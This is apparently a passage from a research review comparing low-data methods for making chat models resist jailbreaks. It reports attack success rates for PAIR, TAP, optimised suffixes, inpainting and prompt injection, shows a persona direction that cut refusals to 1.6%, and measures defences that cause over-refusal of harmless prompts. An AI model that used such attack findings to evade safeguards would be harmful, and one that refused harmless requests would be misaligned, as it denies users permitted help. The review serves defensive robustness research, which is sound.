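In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) added a direction associated with a compliant persona to the activations of a Llama 3.1 model, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing that direction two layers later restored the rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect. Only 42% of the altered model's answers were harmful, and most of the rest were incoherent.

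This shows that a persona can determine whether a model refuses. The persona and refusal directions were almost at right angles (cosine −0.18), so the two interact but are distinct. A compliant persona is also close to the opposite of refusing by definition, so the result is weaker evidence about traits like conscientiousness, and it doesn't show whether 66 statements are enough to change them.

### Results on four models

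On Qwen3-8B, LPA reduced the success rates of direct harmful requests and of five jailbreak methods to zero or nearly zero. The methods included optimised suffixes, and PAIR and TAP, which both use an attacker model. Scores for knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness hardly changed. Merzouk and colleagues averaged over eight training runs, so the result does not depend on one lucky run.

On Llama 3, LAT did better than LPA against direct requests, and the two were about equal against jailbreaks. Le and colleagues had earlier tested Llama 3 and the older Llama 2, using HarmBench requests and a different mix of statements (45 to agree with and 21 to disagree with). The last column gives scores on school-level arithmetic problems.

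| | Direct request | Optimised suffixes | PAIR | TAP | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 17% | 27% | 25% | 26% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3, LAT | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3, CAT | 1% | 1% | 26% | 19% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3, LPA | 5% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2, original | 3% | 40% | 15% | 21% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2, LAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, CAT | 9% | 16% | 37% | 34% | 22.4% |
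| Llama 2, LPA | 3% | 34% | 11% | 20% | 24.3% |

LPA worked very well on Llama 3 and barely at all on Llama 2. Longer training reduced the success rate of suffixes on Llama 2 to 16%, but the model then answered only 60% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 78% originally. Even on Llama 3, the conversation score fell from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10, below LAT's 7.6.

Mistral is an informative test because it has much weaker safeguards to begin with. Merzouk and colleagues gave it eight training steps:

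| | Direct request | Optimised suffixes | Evolved templates | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 79% | 78% | 81% | 73% | 68% |
| Mistral, LPA | 33% | 3% | 1% | 25% | 17% |

The attack success rate dropped by 82% on average across all six tests, including one the table leaves out, where the rate for an older kind of optimised string fell from 74% to 1%. Merzouk and colleagues did not adjust the method to Mistral and expect that doing so would improve these figures.

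Oddly, however, plain harmful requests would succeed more often after LPA than any of the jailbreaks. If the model had become better at acting on the harmfulness of a request, plain requests should be the easiest to refuse. Perhaps LPA mainly makes Mistral refuse, or break down, when a prompt looks unusual. Reading its answers to harmless prompts with strange wording would help to settle this. The 33% for plain requests matters most to a developer, because an attacker can always use one.

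### Over-refusal

Merzouk and colleagues used OR-Bench's hard set of safe prompts to check whether LPA had simply made Qwen3-8B refuse sensitive prompts. The LPA version refused 66% of them, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for the LAT version. Since LPA and LAT had similarly low attack success rates, LPA's robustness can't come just from refusing everything.

Still, the share of these harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 47% to 34%, a drop of more than a quarter.

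The May results were far worse, with LPA refusing 97.3% of the same set and LAT 99.6%. Le and colleagues describe LPA's lower rate as better calibration, but both models refused nearly every prompt. The July study changed both the model and the statements and reports over-refusal only for Qwen3-8B. LPA may therefore still cause severe over-refusal on Llama 3 and Mistral, or the new statements may have fixed the problem.

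### What the ablations imply

Merzouk and colleagues tested the personality hypothesis by changing the statements and answers. They trained each version until direct requests succeeded no more than 5% of the time, then compared scores on a short test of general knowledge. The versions included:

- inverted answers, so that the model learns to agree with "I insult people" and to disagree with "I love to help others";
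- randomly shuffled answers;
- irrelevant traits, namely artistic interests, intellect and sociability;
- the full collection of 3,767 personality statements;
- positive statements, alone or mixed with negative ones.

A low jailbreak success rate is not by itself evidence that a better personality makes models robust. If personality were the only cause, inverted answers should make a model more willing to help with harm, and artistic interests should make little difference. But both of these versions could also reach a low success rate, as could the shuffled version.

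These versions became more robust but suffered severe losses of general ability. A damaged model may give few harmful answers because it can no longer give good answers to anything. The inverted version could also have become safe by becoming unhelpful, since it learned to deny that it loves to help others.

The evidence for the hypothesis is that, at the same level of robustness, the main version scored at least 19% higher on the knowledge test than every other version. Relevant statements with consistent answers therefore seem to keep the model more useful than arbitrary ones do.

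The versions that included positive statements lost more ability than the others while reaching similar robustness. Merzouk and colleagues had not expected this, and it is hard to explain, because agreeing with "I try to follow the rules" expresses much the same trait as disagreeing with "I shirk my duties". They suggest that disagreement suppresses one narrow direction in the activations while agreement constrains many at once, but they stress that this is only an interpretation.

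A simpler possibility is that the model learns to resist jailbreaks without any change in personality. The main version teaches it to say no to unpleasant statements while something inside it pushes toward yes, and refusing a harmful request under a jailbreak is a similar task. One could test this by training on 66 neutral statements, about food or music for instance, with disagreement as the only answer. Merzouk and colleagues propose another test as the next step, which is to compare the direction that LPA strengthens with the model's refusal direction.

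The May study fits the hypothesis better. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers, Llama 3 became more vulnerable to most attacks than the original model, and TAP's success rate rose from 26% to 38%. Their main version took only 11 training steps, so perhaps the content of the answers matters most at first and the general damage outweighs it with longer training.

The instructions in the training prompt end by telling the model that it may decline a question that conflicts with its values, and they supply the words "I'm sorry, I cannot comply with that request". This sentence could have taught the model to refuse, which would undermine the claim that LPA uses no refusal examples. In another ablation, Merzouk and colleagues removed the sentence and trained again. Direct requests then succeeded 4% of the time, within the normal variation between runs, and the model was as useful as before.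 This largely rules out the sentence as the cause of the refusals, although they report the result only for direct requests, not jailbreaks.

### The comparison with LAT

LPA's main appeal is that it matches LAT with far less data, so the comparison depends on how well LAT was set up. Merzouk and colleagues stopped training the LAT model when its usefulness began to decline, and they acknowledge that this left it more vulnerable than in the original work. This is a reasonable way to compare methods at equal usefulness, but they measured usefulness with tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which don't measure over-refusal. By the time training stopped, the LAT model already refused 99% of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

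LAT also did better in its developers' own tests. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes against Llama 3 to 0.9%, while the model's general knowledge score fell only from 63.8% to 61.3%. Their Llama 2 model answered 96.2% of harmless requests, but the one trained with LAT in the May comparison answered only 13%. The two groups used different harmless requests, but the gap is so large that the May version of LAT was probably a poor one. Results for CAT also differ between studies. In the May comparison, it made no difference to PAIR's success rate against Llama 3, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it reduced the rate from 30% to 13%.

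Merzouk and colleagues also argue that LPA generalises better, since only LAT had trained on HarmBench, but LAT's prompts most likely came from AdvBench. And although LPA doesn't train on harmful prompts, its developers used them to choose its settings. In May, for example, Le and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate among those whose loss of general knowledge was at most 2%. The July results on Llama 3 and Mistral are less affected by this, because they reuse most of the settings chosen for Qwen3-8B.

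How much less data LPA uses depends on what one counts. The July figure of 75 times comes from comparing its 66 statements with LAT's 4,947 harmful prompts. Counting LAT's harmless prompts as well would raise it to about 2,600 times. Le and colleagues say their results are comparable to those of methods trained on more than 150,000 examples, but about 97% of the examples they list for LAT are harmless. For CAT they list only 500 harmful prompts, fewer than the 1,200 or so that its published settings imply. By their count, LPA's statements number about 13% of CAT's harmful prompts.

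Harmless conversations are cheap to collect and pose no risk to the people who handle them, so the comparison with harmful prompts matters more here. Not needing a retain set is also an advantage, but mainly because it is convenient and saves computing time.

### What the model already knows

The 66 statements contain no information about which requests are dangerous. A model that learns to deny that it shirks its duties can refuse to help with malware only if it already represents malware as harmful and has some tendency to refuse. LPA therefore depends on whatever examples taught the model to do both, and the count of 66 doesn't include them.

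Models already seem to know a great deal about harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three models after harmful fine-tuning, when they complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test. A simple classifier could still use the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the harmful one more than 97% of the time. The models could still recognise harm, but fine-tuning had broken the link between recognising it and refusing. If jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness, a method could succeed by strengthening that link without teaching the model anything new about harm.

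Models have some of this knowledge before chat training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests to base models, which have had no instruction or safety training after pretraining. A Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a Llama model 47.5%, and Ministral, a small Mistral model, 29.5%. Developers may have filtered the pretraining text or added examples of safe behaviour to it. Orgad and colleagues also found refusals in pretrained Qwen models. They class Mistral's chat model as having had no explicit safety training.

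LPA's results on direct requests fall in roughly the same order. It worked best on Qwen, nearly as well on Llama 3 and least well on Mistral. The model versions differ, and three model families are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this order if LPA mostly strengthens refusals that a model has already learned. However, a model's existing safeguards don't ensure that LPA will protect it against jailbreaks. Llama 2 had extensive safety training and already refused nearly all direct requests, yet LPA gave it little protection.

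A stricter test would apply LPA to a model whose developers had kept refusals out of both pretraining and fine-tuning. If the model became robust, that would be strong evidence that harmful prompts are unnecessary. Otherwise, one could conclude at most that a model may not need more harmful prompts once it has learned from many.

### Other training without harmful prompts

Improving a model's traits does not always make it better at refusing harmful requests. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether models less eager to please would refuse more of these requests. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary examples. In some runs, they added an activation associated with sycophancy during training and removed it afterwards. The added activation already supplied the sycophancy, so training did less to build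 it into the weights.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, this lowered the largest model's rate of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points but raised its refusal of direct harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, it lowered sycophancy by 43 points but also lowered refusal by 7.1 points. Random directions sometimes improved refusal just as much.

The method worked better when the user pressed the model to comply by expressing praise, trust or disappointment. In those cases it raised refusal by 14.5 to 26.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning, though much of this gain only restored refusal that training on sycophantic answers had weakened. Changing a trait may therefore help against attacks that appeal to that trait without making a model refuse harmful requests in general. Wang and colleagues did not search adversarially for worst-case activations,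 and such a search might be what makes LPA more effective.

Training on values looks more promising, but the data used are less suitable for testing whether harmful prompts can be left out. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to express values such as honesty, empathy and fairness. Positive values made the models safer, though all of the values also made them more validating and sycophantic. The training examples came from existing collections of preferred and rejected answers, two of which were built partly for safety training, so they probably included harmful prompts.

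A third approach changes the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well. This reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect survived later training. The result suggests that a model can acquire good tendencies from descriptions of good behaviour, without examples of harmful requests and refusals. But misalignment scores do not measure resistance to jailbreaks, and pretraining on extra documents takes much longer than LPA's few minutes.

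### Untested attacks and larger models

The most important test LPA still lacks is against natural rewrites of harmful requests. The five jailbreak methods in both studies do not include changes of tense, translations or the inpainting prompts that broke MixAT. Le and colleagues did test politely worded HarmBench requests, one of six further collections of harmful requests on which Llama 3's average error rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. But polite wording is a mild rewrite, and the original model already handled most of these collections well.

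Testing LPA against forced openings would be just as informative, because LPA never trains on harmful answers and may do little once a model has begun to write one. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to reduce the success rate of forced openings against Llama 3 from 48.8% to 6.8%.

Merzouk and colleagues ran the optimised-string attacks directly against the trained models, so part of their evaluation was adaptive. They did not design an attack against LPA itself, such as one that exploits the self-assessment framing of its training prompts. The largest model in either study has 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether 66 statements would affect a much larger one.

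As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated LPA. The two studies come from overlapping teams, and their findings conflict on over-refusal and the effect of inverted answers. A replication on the same models, with a fully trained version of LAT for comparison, would therefore be useful.

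## Where the views can be tested against each other

The four views lead to different predictions about which changes to training would help. If robustness inherently takes many examples, no method should make a model very robust with only a hundred. If the training prompts cover too little of ordinary language, adding new wordings should help more than adding new kinds of harm. If training should target harmful answers, the choice of answers should matter more than the choice of prompts. If harmful prompts can be left out, a model trained without any should still become robust. Researchers designed few experiments to compare these predictions, but several results bear on them.

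### More behaviours or more wordings?

On the coverage view, a developer with 100 behaviours should write more versions of each before looking for another 100. The view that robustness inherently needs more data predicts only that robustness keeps rising with the total amount of data, so it gives no reason to prefer new versions over new behaviours.

In experiments that changed only the wordings, more varied wordings worked better, as when Klerings and colleagues mixed grammatical forms and Hu and colleagues generated more prompts for each behaviour. *TRIDENT* (2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3.1 model on the same harmful requests, which were put in the past tense for the first version, disguised by a single automatic method for the second, and disguised in a wide range of ways for the third. The third version was the safest, and it also resisted some kinds of disguise that were missing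 from its training.

The evidence on the number of behaviours is thinner. Zhang and colleagues went from 100 harmful questions to 20 with only a small loss of robustness, but each question came with several harmful answers. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes training a Qwen2.5 model to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying. The model was trained on subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples from a collection of 80,000, and 500 were enough for strong robustness against three kinds of jailbreak. This is evidence against needing thousands. But a smaller subset has both fewer behaviours and fewer wordings, so the result can't show which matters.

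The behaviours still have to cover the main kinds of harm, since Zou and colleagues found that training on cybercrime alone carried over poorly to other categories. Once they do, adding new wordings of the same behaviours seems more useful than adding more behaviours, though nobody has compared the two directly.

### Can a few examples reach a general notion of harm?

If a model already has a general notion of harm, a few examples might be enough to connect it to refusal, and the lower limit Schmidt and colleagues proved would not apply. LPA depends on such a notion, and Safe Unlearning depends on something similar.

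Classifiers trained on models' activations showed that models usually detect harm, but whether they then refuse seems to depend partly on chance.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took 25 collections of pretraining text and three separate pretraining runs on each. They gave every resulting model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models of a billion parameters. Then they measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and correlated the results between models:

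| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A correlation of 0.8 is still high, partly because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the most effectively disguised ones. But two models with identical data and safety training had noticeably different weak points. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

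Even if models share a notion of harm, safety training does not connect it to refusal in the same way each time. A hundred examples might make one model resist jailbreaks but leave another partly vulnerable. This difference could be one reason LPA worked so well on Llama 3 and barely at all on Llama 2, although the two models differ in many other ways.

### Do low-data defences survive attacks made for them?

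A defence trained on little data might have learned to block only the attacks its developers tried. An attacker who studies the defence and looks for other attacks would then get through.

Published defences have a poor record against attacks adapted to them, whatever data the defences used. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences with such attacks and large amounts of computation. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Circuit breakers, which had an average attack success rate of 3.8% on Llama 3 in their developers' tests, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. Where the researchers compared it with human attackers, an automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition together succeeded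 every time. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, raised attack success against a jailbreak detector from a reported 0% to as much as 53%.

This doesn't show that the defences failed because they used little data. Safe Unlearning, LPA and DAT were not among the 12 tested, and several of the 12 don't train the chat model. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They argue that only training that searches for worst-case attacks has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. By that standard, CAT, LAT and LPA have a better chance of being robust than circuit breakers or Safe Unlearning.

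The best adaptive test of a low-data defence is in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026). Shah, Brinkmann and Angell trained models on about 100 harmful requests, each paired with one jailbreak version, plus 100 harmless prompts. A model usually refuses the plain request already, so the training aims to make it treat the disguised version the same way.

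Chat software puts fixed markers after the user's text to show where the reply begins. These markers, usually about six tokens, are the same for both versions of a request. Activation consistency training makes the model's activations at those tokens match. For a plain request $x$ and its disguised version $x'$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t\in T}\big\|\mathbf{h}^{\ell,t}_{\theta}(x')-\mathbf{h}^{\ell,t}_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2,$$

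where $\mathbf{h}^{\ell,t}$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $T$ is the set of shared tokens, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The same loss on harmless prompts, each paired with itself, keeps the model's other behaviour in place. Nobody has to write a refusal or a harmful answer. However, a model that complies with the plain request has no refusal to copy.

The method comes from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, which used 830 to 1,330 training pairs. In that paper, matching the model's written output instead of its activations was slightly more effective on ordinary chat models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes another version that, like the one in May, used 100 HarmBench requests for training and 100 others for testing.

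Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, using 15 behaviours. Each attacker had 40 attempts at each of 85 other behaviours, and a single harmful answer counted as a success. The figures for undefended models cover all 100 behaviours.

| Model | Undefended | Matching activations | Matching output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 6% |
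| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 30% | 58% |

The 0% result on Qwen3-8B is strong evidence against the idea that robustness always takes thousands of harmful prompts. When the researchers replaced the models' own reasoning with reasoning that argued for complying, all five models trained with the defence still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained to match output complied.

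This result has limits. The attacker started from examples of the same general kind of jailbreak as the training pairs, so it may not have tried attacks very different from those pairs. The researchers did not test attacks that use the defended model's gradients. Qwen3-8B's general knowledge score also fell from 80.3% to 75.0%. Even after Qwen3-8B was trained on 500 pairs, a trained attacker still succeeded 59% of the time with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads.

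A follow-up experiment suggests why so few pairs were enough. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original activations to get one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting them from the trained model lowered refusals to 1%. Training apparently strengthened something the model could already do. But the effect was partial on three of the five models, and the strength that worked on Qwen3-8B also made the original model refuse 21% of harmless prompts.

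### Low attack success or refusal of everything suspicious?

Every method in this field could lower its attack success rate simply by making the model refuse more. A rough check is to compare it with a model that refuses at random. Suppose training makes a model refuse an extra share $r$ of all prompts, harmful or not. If attacks used to succeed at a rate $A_0$ and the model used to answer a share $S_0$ of safe prompts, the new rates are

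$$A=(1-r)A_0,\qquad S=(1-r)S_0.$$

A defence that refuses prompts indiscriminately reduces attack success and the share of safe prompts answered by the same factor. A defence has therefore learned to tell harmful prompts from safe ones only if attack success falls by a larger factor than the share of safe prompts answered.

If Qwen3-8B refused prompts at random, at the over-refusal rate Merzouk and colleagues measured after LPA, attack success would fall by only 28%. It actually fell almost to zero. For their version of LAT, random refusal would explain a 98% fall. Beating random refusal is only a minimum requirement, because a model that refuses any prompt containing an alarming word will also meet it.

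Two methods should be compared at the same rate of over-refusal. If method A has an attack success rate of 5% and refuses 60% of safe prompts, while method B has 15% and 20%, neither is clearly better. But most methods have a setting that trades attack success against over-refusal, such as the weight on the retain loss or the length of training. If B could reach 3% attack success at 60% refusal, it would be the better method, and its original 15% would reflect a gentler setting.

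Hu and colleagues varied the weight of DAT's retain loss and the number of search steps, and plotted resistance to inpainting against the share of XSTest's safe prompts answered. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every level of helpfulness they tried. When they set DAT to answer almost as many safe prompts as the original model, it was still about as robust as the older methods. These results are better evidence than their main table, which shows each method at a single setting, but they cover only inpainting.

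Measured over-refusal also depends on which safe prompts are used. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but on XSTest they refused 8 and 16 percentage points more than the undefended model. General ability tests are therefore a poor measure of over-refusal. Even two tests designed to measure it can give different results. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), adding an instruction that encourages refusal raised the share of unanswered harmless prompts from 8% to 39% on one set, while the same defence left 86% unanswered on OR-Bench. Matching two methods by their over-refusal rates is therefore meaningful only if both rates are measured on the same prompts.

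The comparison should also use the same model, because *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the amount of over-refusal a defence causes depends on the model it protects. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a related point about attack success in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*. Newer models resist many jailbreaks without a defence, so the defence may contribute little to a low attack success rate, and researchers should report the improvement over the undefended model.

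### Small samples and unreliable judges

Many of the success rates in this literature come from 40 or 100 behaviours. Another 40 behaviours of the same kind would give a somewhat different rate, and the Wilson interval estimates how different. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ behaviours, the 95% interval runs between

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

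When there are no successes, $p=0$, the square root becomes $z/2n$, and the upper end simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}.$$

With no successes in 40 trials, the interval's upper end is 8.8%, and with none in 100 it is 3.7%. CAPO stopped every PAIR attempt on Phi-3-mini, but the test had only 40 behaviours, so the true success rate could plausibly be 8%. For Qwen3-8B, with no successes in 85 trials, the upper end is 4.3%. Lowering that to 1% would take about 380 behaviours with no successes, which is nearly all of HarmBench's text behaviours.

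The same formula shows which differences could be due to chance. On Llama 3, MixAT had a worst-case success rate of 25% (interval 14% to 40%) in its plain version and 15% (7% to 29%) with optimised suffixes, both from 40 behaviours. These intervals overlap, so the apparent improvement may be luck. The gap between DAT's 36% (27% to 46%) and MixAT's 77% (68% to 84%), from 100 behaviours each, is far too large to be luck.

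These intervals assume that the judge labels each answer correctly. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human ratings of answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judge models did little better than chance at matching the human ratings. HarmBench's judge agreed with people on 45% of a Llama 3.1 model's answers to direct requests and 58% of a Gemma model's. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because nearly all of them made the same mistake on some behaviours.

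The sample makes the judges look worse than they are in everyday use because it includes only answers that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That left out the easy cases, especially plain refusals. By the researchers' counts, people considered only 22% of the flagged answers harmful, although the paper reverses the percentages. In a separate audit, Chang and colleagues corrected their judge's average non-refusal rate from 53% to about 28%.

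False alarms inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a hundred, an attack with 100 independent attempts will appear to succeed 63% of the time against a model that always refuses. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, random variation looked like the strongest attack before they corrected for false alarms and the weakest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per behaviour before counting a success. They also identified 41 behaviours that are easier to judge, on which average accuracy rises to 70%.

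A judge's false alarms can make a good defence look bad, but they can't produce the 0% on Qwen3-8B. A judge that misses harmful answers could, and Schwinn and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. They also did not test models with trained defences, whose unusual replies, such as the garbled text from circuit breakers, may be even harder to judge.

### Seven methods compared

In this table, "standard" means testers ran existing attacks on the trained model, and "purpose-built" means they adapted or trained an attack to target the defence. The over-refusal column gives the share of safe prompts that the model failed to answer before and after training.

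| Method | Harmful examples | Benign examples | Rewrites tested | Adaptive attack tested | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | about 1,200 | about 8,500 | polite wording, inpainting | standard | XSTest: 34% to 54% |
| Targeted LAT | 4,947 | 165,297 | languages, inpainting | standard | XSTest: 34% to 56%; OR-Bench: 53% to 99% |
| Circuit breakers | up to 2,400 | includes XSTest prompts | translation, inpainting | purpose-built: 100% success | XSTest: 34% to 33% |
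| DAT | 1,600, from 100 behaviours | drawn from 200,000 chats | languages, inpainting | standard | XSTest: 34% to 54% |
| Safe Unlearning | 100 | 1,000 | disguised requests | standard | XSTest: 4% to as much as 30% |
| Activation consistency training | about 100 pairs | 100 | rewrites by an attacker model | purpose-built: 0% to 30% success | not tested |
| LPA | none (66 statements) | none | polite wording | standard | OR-Bench: 53% to 66% |

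None of the three methods that use the least harmful data has results for all three of natural rewrites, a purpose-built attack and over-refusal. Activation consistency training comes closest to covering the attacks, but its developers did not measure how often the trained models refuse safe prompts. LPA and Safe Unlearning have over-refusal figures but no results against a purpose-built attack. The rows also come from different models and judges, so small differences between them mean little.

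### An experiment that would decide

The most useful experiment would vary behaviours and wordings separately, with one method and one model. For example, researchers could train a model with CAT on 25, 100 or 400 behaviours, each in 1, 4 or 16 wordings. This gives nine training sets with the following numbers of prompts:

| | 1 wording | 4 wordings | 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 behaviours | 25 | 100 | 400 |
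| 100 behaviours | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 400 behaviours | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

Each run would draw the same total number of harmful prompts, counting repeats, and use the same retain set. The 25 behaviours should cover the same categories of harm as the 400, so that the smaller set is not also narrower.

The three sets of 400 prompts are the most informative. If only the total number of prompts matters, models trained on each set should do about equally well. Under the coverage view, the set with 25 behaviours in 16 wordings each should do best on new kinds of rewrite. If the main limit is knowledge of particular harms, the set with 400 behaviours in one wording each should do best.

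Two additions would test the other views as well. Training on 25 behaviours, each worded one way but paired with 16 harmful answers, would show whether varied answers can replace varied prompts. Applying LPA to the same model would show how well it resists jailbreaks when trained without harmful prompts.

The test has to use rewrite types absent from training. If the training prompts are worded as commands, statements and polite requests, the test could use the past tense, conditionals, other languages and inpainting. A second round could swap some types between training and test. The test behaviours should come from a different collection than the training behaviours. With 400 test behaviours, an observed success rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 24%, compared with 13% to 29% with 100 behaviours.

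For each training set, the researchers would try several weights on the retain loss and compare models that refuse the same share of safe prompts. The safe prompts should include some rewritten in the same ways as the harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses every question about the past would look robust.

The experiment can start with one model, but the findings of Chang and colleagues are a reason to repeat it on others. When they compared two collections of pretraining text using one model trained on each, they misjudged which collection produced more vulnerable models 23% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per collection instead of one reduced the typical error in a collection's average vulnerability from 3.4 percentage points to 2.0.

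Nine training sets, three retain weights and three base models make 81 runs. At CAT's original settings, all 81 would take about 19 million passes through the model, roughly a ninth of what a single R2D2 run takes. Testing would probably cost more than training, especially if the researchers also train an attacker against each of the main models and have people check a sample of the answers, including some that the judge classified as harmless.
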